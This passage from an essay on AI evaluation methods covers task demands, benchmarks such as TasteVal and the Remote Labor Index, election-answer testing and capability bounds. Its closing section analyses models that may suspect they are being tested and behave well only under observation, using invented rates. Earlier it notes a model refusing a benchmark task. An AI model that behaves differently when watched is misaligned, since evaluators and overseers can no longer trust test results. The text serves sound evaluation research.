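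Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time, fitting each method to the lowest-scoring 80% of models on that task, and predicting the scores of the other 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new model, 1.47 for an existing method that extracts capacities without allowing for measurement error, and 3.56 for size alone. The new model beat the existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 70% of its advantage came from one task, on temporal sequences. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which had the different purpose of tracking models during training, reports that a separate one-dimensional ability for each benchmark worked better than a model with several dimensions.

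Researchers have to name the factors in a factor model themselves. Kearns looked at which tasks loaded on each factor and described the third as involving several steps of reasoning and keeping track of changes. Someone else might have called it the ability to handle long questions. A stricter test would be to specify in advance which tasks should load together, which Kearns recommends as the next step.

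A factor model also can't isolate a demand that all the tests share. Every task in this dataset was multiple choice, scored by which letter the language model assigned the highest probability. If some language models are bad at picking letters, they score lower on every task, and the factor model includes this in a common factor rather than in the error. The researcher with the fern stories would have the same problem if all the tests required JSON.

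### Read the errors

The small model got 72 of the 200 stories right in JSON. The researcher reads all 128 failures, of which 80 are unreadable replies and 48 are valid JSON with the wrong answer.

In 46 of the replies the program couldn't read, a person can see the right answer, often with a quotation mark missing next to it. A more forgiving program, or a second language model that extracts answers, could recover these. Bean and colleagues warn that researchers must validate an extractor model because it can introduce biases. For example, it might interpret a vague reply as the answer it would have given. Researchers could detect this by comparing the model's extractions with a person's on a few hundred replies, including both correct and incorrect ones.

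The researcher has the model retry the 48 questions it got wrong, this time writing out its reasoning before the JSON. It now gets 8 right. In 22 of the remaining 40, the reasoning concludes that the last event in the story must be the cause because it came last. In 12, it gets a fact in the story wrong, and in 6 it reaches the right answer but the JSON contains a wrong one. Of the original 48 errors, only the 22 look like failures of causal reasoning.

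Written reasoning is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, so the researcher should treat the 22 as a hypothesis. If the model favours the last event, its answers should change when the same stories are told with the events in a different order. If they don't change, the explanation was wrong.

Errors reveal more when the reply contains more than a verdict. The n-back memory task is a good example, because a model can name the earlier letter as well as say whether it matches the current one. Gong, Wan and Wang (2024) had found that GPT-3.5's scores dropped from 1-back to 3-back, and concluded that its working memory holds about three items, much like a person's. Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis questioned this in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*

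Each model received 50 sequences of 24 letters, in which 8 letters matched the one *n* places back. A model that always said "different" would be right two thirds of the time, so the "same" or "different" answers alone are a poor guide to whether a model is doing the task. All eight models named the right letter every time on 1-back. On 2-back, the four weakest named it only 9% to 15% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-3.5 and 99% for Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen 1.5 14B, the weakest, almost always named the letter just before the current one, as if it were doing 1-back.

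A memory limit could produce the same error if a model that can't retrieve the letter two places back gives the nearest one instead. Two further tests make this less likely. Hu and Lewis gave Qwen practice sequences of only four letters, which require little memory, and corrected it after each one. In ten attempts it never got two in a row right. When they had models write out the current letter and the two before it, the weak models improved a great deal, so they could find the right letter once the format spelled out what to do.

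That format also made the task easier by letting the models rehearse the recent letters. People in these experiments don't have time to do that, so Hu and Lewis did not count the higher scores as a measure of working memory. The results also don't show that weak models have good memories, because a model that does 1-back when given the 2-back task hasn't been tested on 2-back.

Even the strongest model, Llama, did better when the prompt included worked examples. On 10-back, it named the right letter 57% of the time and gave the right verdict 72% of the time, not far above the 67% it would have scored by always answering "different". When the prompt first showed worked sequences from 1-back up to 10-back, letter accuracy rose to 72% and verdict accuracy to 85%.

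Repeating a test can also help researchers interpret failures. Bean and colleagues describe an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues in which the highest scores came from replies that the models were unlikely to give. The models could do the tasks, but a single attempt would usually not have shown this. Repetition wouldn't help much with the fern stories, because a model that guesses between "yes" and "no" will be right on some tries anyway.

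Right answers need checking too. The small model's 70% on plain answers might come from knowing that frost kills plants, without any reasoning about the story. To test this, the researcher can write stories in which familiar knowledge leads to the wrong answer, such as one about an imaginary plant that frost revives. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, used the same idea with invented languages whose rules conflict with common patterns in text, describing the rules but giving no sample output. For every rule, at least one of their five model set-ups showed clear signs of following it.

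If the small model still scored about 70% on the stories about imaginary plants, familiar facts could not explain its success. A fall to 50% would be harder to interpret, because setting aside the usual facts about frost is also a demand. The researcher could ask the model what frost does to the plant in the story. If it answers that frost revives the plant but still gets the main question wrong, it has picked up the unfamiliar fact but failed to reason from it.

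## Which demands should an evaluation keep, given its goal?

The small model in the fern example scored 36% when it had to answer in JSON and 70% when it was allowed to answer in plain text. Someone who wants to know whether the model can reason about causes should use the 70% score. A firm whose software reads only JSON should use the 36% score, or the 60% score if the software retries unreadable replies.

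Hu and Frank advise researchers to specify the auxiliary demands an evaluation might impose and consider how these interact with its goal. They mention two goals: to reveal what a model knows and to test it adversarially. People also evaluate models to predict how they will perform in use, to rank them, and to estimate how much harm someone could do with them. The table is a rough guide.

| Goal | What to do with demands | Error that usually costs more | What a high score supports | What a low score supports |
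|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal a capacity | Remove as many as possible | Missing a capacity | The model has it, if systems without it fail the test | The capacity is weak or absent |
| Search for failures | Keep those that users impose, and add harder ones | Missing a failure | This search found little | The model fails under these conditions |
| Predict performance in use | Keep those of the real setting, remove the rest | Overrating the model | Similar success in similar use | The model isn't ready for that use in that set-up |
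| Rank models | Make them equal for all models | Putting the wrong model first | This model did better than the others here | This model did worse than the others here |
| Bound possible misuse | Remove any that a determined user could remove | Underrating the model | The risk needs attention | Very little, unless the testers tried hard |

### Taking the coding out of research

A model with good ideas for experiments can still fail at research because it writes bad code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is meant to measure only how well a model designs experiments and interprets their results, so it divides the work between two agents. The model under evaluation, called the Researcher, describes each experiment and reads a report on it, but cannot run code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the program and puts the result into the format the scoring script requires.

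The benchmark has eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting the data to train a model on. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who used the same Coder and had the same budget. Nobody told the Coder whether it was working for a person or a model.

The main measure compares the best expert attempt on a task with the model's attempt, at a score that both reached:

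compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed / GPU hours the model needed

If the expert finished with a certain score after 40 hours and the model passed it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). OpenAI's older o1 got 0.07. o1 did no programming, so bad programming can't explain its result. Removing a demand therefore makes a low score more informative too.

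The split could have introduced a new demand, since the Researcher has to explain its ideas in words and never sees the code. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80 when it worked alone and 0.84 when it worked through the Coder. The ratio is 1.05, but its confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so the split could still have a sizeable effect in either direction. The check also used a model that codes as well as the Coder does, and a weaker programmer would presumably gain more from the split.

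In most of TasteVal, the Researcher gets a score after each experiment, measured on data much like the final test. Real research seldom provides such a clear signal, and researchers often have to build their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function in four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts they were compared with had worked on the easier version. But drops this large would matter to anyone applying the headline result to a real laboratory.

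Whether building a measure of progress is an auxiliary demand depends on the claim. It is auxiliary to the claim that Opus 5.5 chooses experiments efficiently once somebody has defined success and supplied a good programmer. The 2.3 figure supports that claim for tasks like these, but not the claim that Opus 5.5 could lead a research project. Leading a project would also include choosing a problem worth solving, which Jaffe and Sherburn don't measure.

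Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusal as missing data, which makes sense for a test of capacity, since refusing a task doesn't show that the model would do it badly. But a laboratory that needed the work done would count the refusal as a failure.

Missing a capacity is usually the worse error in this kind of study. If researchers wrongly credit a model with a capacity, they can find out by giving the same test to a system that lacks it. If they wrongly declare it absent, they have less reason to look again. (This assumes that somebody does run the control, which is often optimistic.)

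### Looking for failures

A developer who wants to find a model's faults before release should instead keep every demand that users are likely to impose, including long documents, unclear questions and misleading options. Users won't remove these difficulties, and a customer who loses money because the model misread an instruction is no better off if the model could have done the calculation. The developer should then add worse demands, much as a researcher might choose wrong answers that closely resemble the right one.

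Keeping a demand can reveal a failure that a simpler test would miss. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a job in which an AI agent had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a floor plan and realistic pictures of the result. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but had made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, and a test that asked only for the picture would have missed this.

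When such a search finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how the search was done. Suppose a tester draws *n* conversations at random from ordinary use and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3 / n. With 300 conversations, the failure rate is probably below 1%, which would still allow nearly 10,000 failures a day in a service with a million daily conversations.

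This calculation doesn't work for cases that the tester picked because they looked difficult. If a model fails 40 of 100 such cases, users won't necessarily see it fail 40% of the time. The result shows only that these failures happen and where to look for more.

Researchers have often drawn broader conclusions from a model's failures than the evidence supports. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman warned that language technology researchers were playing down the field's successes, often in reaction to hype, and making false or misleading claims about the limits of the best systems. Bowman thought this damaged their credibility and made it harder to prepare for more capable systems. The warning predates ChatGPT, but readers can still easily mistake a real failure in one model under one set of conditions for something that AI can't do.

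### Keeping the demands of paid work

Clients who pay for a logo or a floor plan want the whole job done. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including animation, architecture, audio and data analysis. Each comes with a written brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The professionals spent a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours per project.

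Three human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

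In the Remote Labor Index's first round of tests, 17.6% of the agents' deliveries had corrupted, empty or unusable files, and 35.7% were incomplete. The index rightly counts corrupted files as failures, because a client can't use a file that doesn't open. In a test of visual design, a corrupted file would be an auxiliary problem, and the researcher would want to repair it before judging the design. TasteVal's Coder handles such problems.

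Even this benchmark adds a small demand that clients don't impose, because the agents have to deliver files that the evaluators' viewing platform can display. Mazeika and colleagues reduce the effect by giving the agents a list of supported formats before they start.

Automation rates have risen quickly. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that AI systems were far from able to do the diverse work of the remote labour market. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

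Some of the rise to 15.8% may have come from the scaffold, which the Center for AI Safety had improved, rather than from better models. Agents now had a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Without scores for the 2025 models in the new set-up, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the scaffold. This matters less to a firm that wants to predict the results it would get, as long as it uses a similar set-up.

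The benchmark leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that involves talking to a client or colleagues. Its briefs contain enough information to do the job, whereas a freelancer may have to find out what the client wants. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI can automate whole digital professions. That seems right. An automation rate of 41.3% is good evidence that Fable 5.2 can complete many well-specified freelance projects, but much weaker evidence that it could replace the freelancers.

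A client also can't assume that an agent will succeed at a job just because the job is short. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on jobs that took professionals longer. An agent can fail to transcribe music that a skilled person transcribes quickly, yet finish in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular job, and a client would do better to try the agent on a sample of its own work.

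### Testing the version that people use

Predictions can also go wrong because researchers test a different product from the one people use. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of how seven AI services answer voters' questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the test had collected 151,872 answers on 63 close races by late October.

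McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), a story for the American broadcaster NPR, reports the results for October. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. In one case, the registration deadlines Claude gave voters in a Michigan district were later than the real ones.

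Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. Software companies use this interface to build their own products, but most voters who consult Claude presumably use the website or the app. The objection is serious because anything the website adds to the model is part of what a voter gets. A test of what voters read should therefore include the safeguards, though a test of what Claude knows about elections would not need them.

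The testers replied that they had got similar results on the web interface. If so, the objection doesn't account for Claude's error rate. The two versions could still make different mistakes at similar rates, so the most convincing check would be to ask both the same questions on the same day and compare their answers one by one.

An overall error rate also doesn't show how many wrong answers voters receive, because they don't use all the services equally. To estimate that, a researcher would have to weight each service by its share of voters' questions:

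share of wrong answers = Σ (service's share of questions × service's error rate)

Suppose there were only two services, one wrong 10% of the time and the other 33%. If voters split their questions evenly between them, about 22% of the answers they read would be wrong. If the first service received 80% of the questions, about 15% would be wrong.

The errors also differ in how much harm they can do. According to McQue, 5.9% of the answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. This number is probably more useful to an election official than the 13.9%. Overrating a chatbot is the worse mistake here, since a voter who distrusts a correct answer can still look it up, while one who trusts a wrong deadline may lose the chance to vote.

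### Equal demands and fair rankings

People who only want to know which model is better can use a test that scores every model too low, as long as it ranks the models correctly. But the same demand can affect models differently, even when all of them get the same questions, tools, budget and number of attempts, as is usually advised. In the fern example, the large model leads the small one by 52 points in JSON and by 20 in plain text. Hu and Frank found that demands tend to lower weaker models' scores more, which suggests that many rankings exaggerate the gap between strong and weak models in this way.

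The output format can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A scores 80% in plain text and 60% in JSON, while model B scores 75% and 74%. A is better at the reasoning, but B is better for a firm that needs JSON. Either format is fair if both models use it, but which one to choose depends on what the ranking is for.

Equal budgets raise a similar problem. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, allows $30 per project. In the later tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, because Fable 5 costs more per token and would otherwise have run out of money on many projects. The larger budget is reasonable if the aim is to see what each model can do when it finishes the job. But a client with $50 to spend would want a ranking at $50, which the published scores don't provide.

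Refusals can also distort a ranking if a model skips a task that is difficult for the others. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore rescored every model on the seven tasks that neither Opus 5.5 nor Fable 5.1 refused. The multiplier for Opus 5.5 hardly changed, at 2.25, and Fable 5.1 had 1.68. Their confidence intervals overlap a great deal (1.16 to 4.29 and 0.76 to 3.81), but most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks were in the test, and both models were tested on the same ones. The overlap therefore makes their order look less certain than it is. It would be better to calculate the ratio between the two models on each task and put a confidence interval around that.

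A measure can be good enough for ranking models and still be unusable for predicting how much of their work clients would accept. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, an AI agent that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept the work. Its scores ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is an identical order). But it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. A firm that relied on the judge would expect two to three times as much usable work from these models as it would get.

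Even the human ranking is somewhat uncertain. The scores of 6.25% and 8.33% correspond to 15 and 20 projects out of 240. If we treat the two results as independent, the difference of 2.1 points is smaller than its standard error of 2.4, so a slightly different set of projects could have reversed the order. Fable 5's lead of 7.5 points over Opus 4.8 is about two and a half standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

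### What a determined user could get

Governments and developers also test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. They need an upper limit on what the model can do, so they should remove any obstacle that a determined user could remove. These obstacles include a clumsy prompt, missing tools, a small budget and, often, the model's refusals.

Anthropic's latest models show why a refusal is weak evidence about a model's capacity. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology so that anyone can use it, while approved organisations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Fable could score low on a hacking test just because its safeguards worked. Anyone who stole the model or got around the safeguards would have Mythos's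 capabilities.

Outside testers had this problem with an earlier version. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the less capable Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the handover rate was 100%, so a score would have at least partly measured Opus 4.8.

Refusals are also worth testing, but separately from capability. Testers who want to know what a model could contribute to an attack should use a version that doesn't refuse, because counting refusals as failures would make the model look less capable than it is. If they want to know whether the public product is safe, they should leave the safeguards on and try to defeat them.

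Removing refusals isn't enough if the testers then give the model a poor scaffold and one attempt. Attackers can try again, and repeated attempts turn a small chance of success into a large one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Repeated attempts help an attacker most when success is easy to recognise, as when a program breaks into a system, and much less when checking each attempt requires an expensive experiment. A tester who reported only the 2% average would badly understate the risk in the first case.

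More effort by the testers can raise a model's score in ways that are hard to foresee. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 5.0 chose experiments more efficiently when it had more tokens to think with, and they list limited elicitation among the reasons their scores may be too low. The Center for AI Safety gives its agents better tools and more time so that a weak set-up doesn't lead it to underestimate what they can do. Underestimating a model's ability to do freelance work misleads a client about what to buy, while underestimating its dangerous capabilities could lead a developer to release it without the safeguards it needs.

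A low score can therefore support only the conditional conclusion that testers with these tools, this budget and this much skill could not get the model to do the task. That conclusion is stronger when the testers' resources are closer to those of a capable attacker, and it weakens as new tools appear after the test. Overrating a model can also do harm by keeping a useful product from people who would benefit. A developer can correct that mistake after further tests, but it can't take back a model it underrated once the weights are published.

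### When a model suspects a test

Some evaluations measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. For example, a developer may want to know whether an agent stays within its instructions when breaking them would be easier. Better elicitation doesn't help much here, because pushing the model towards a behaviour changes the tendency the developer wants to measure. The test has to resemble ordinary use, but the model may detect differences between the two.

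Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share *q* of the test cases, and that it misbehaves at rate *a* when it suspects one and at rate *b* when it doesn't. The test then gives

observed rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of evaluation cases, never misbehaves when it does, and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. The evaluation would show a misbehavior rate of 0.4%. If the model never suspected a test in ordinary use, its rate there would be 10%, which is 25 times higher.

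These rates of misbehaviour are invented. The finding about Mythos 5.2 doesn't imply that it behaves worse when nobody is testing it. A model can suspect that it is in a test and still act as it otherwise would. It may also suspect a test during ordinary work, which would make the test more representative than it seems. But an evaluator can't tell from the low rate alone whether a model behaves well in general or only under observation.

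Trying to separate the two by looking only at the cases without suspicion leaves few cases to study. If the model suspected a test in 96% of 1,000 cases, only 40 would remain. Those 40 may also be unusual, perhaps because they offer less opportunity to misbehave and so look less like a test. A more informative experiment would present the same situation in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one that closely copies real work. If the model behaved worse in the realistic version, its good behaviour in the other would be poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. If it behaved equally well in both, the developer would still have to check that the realistic version had made it less suspicious.
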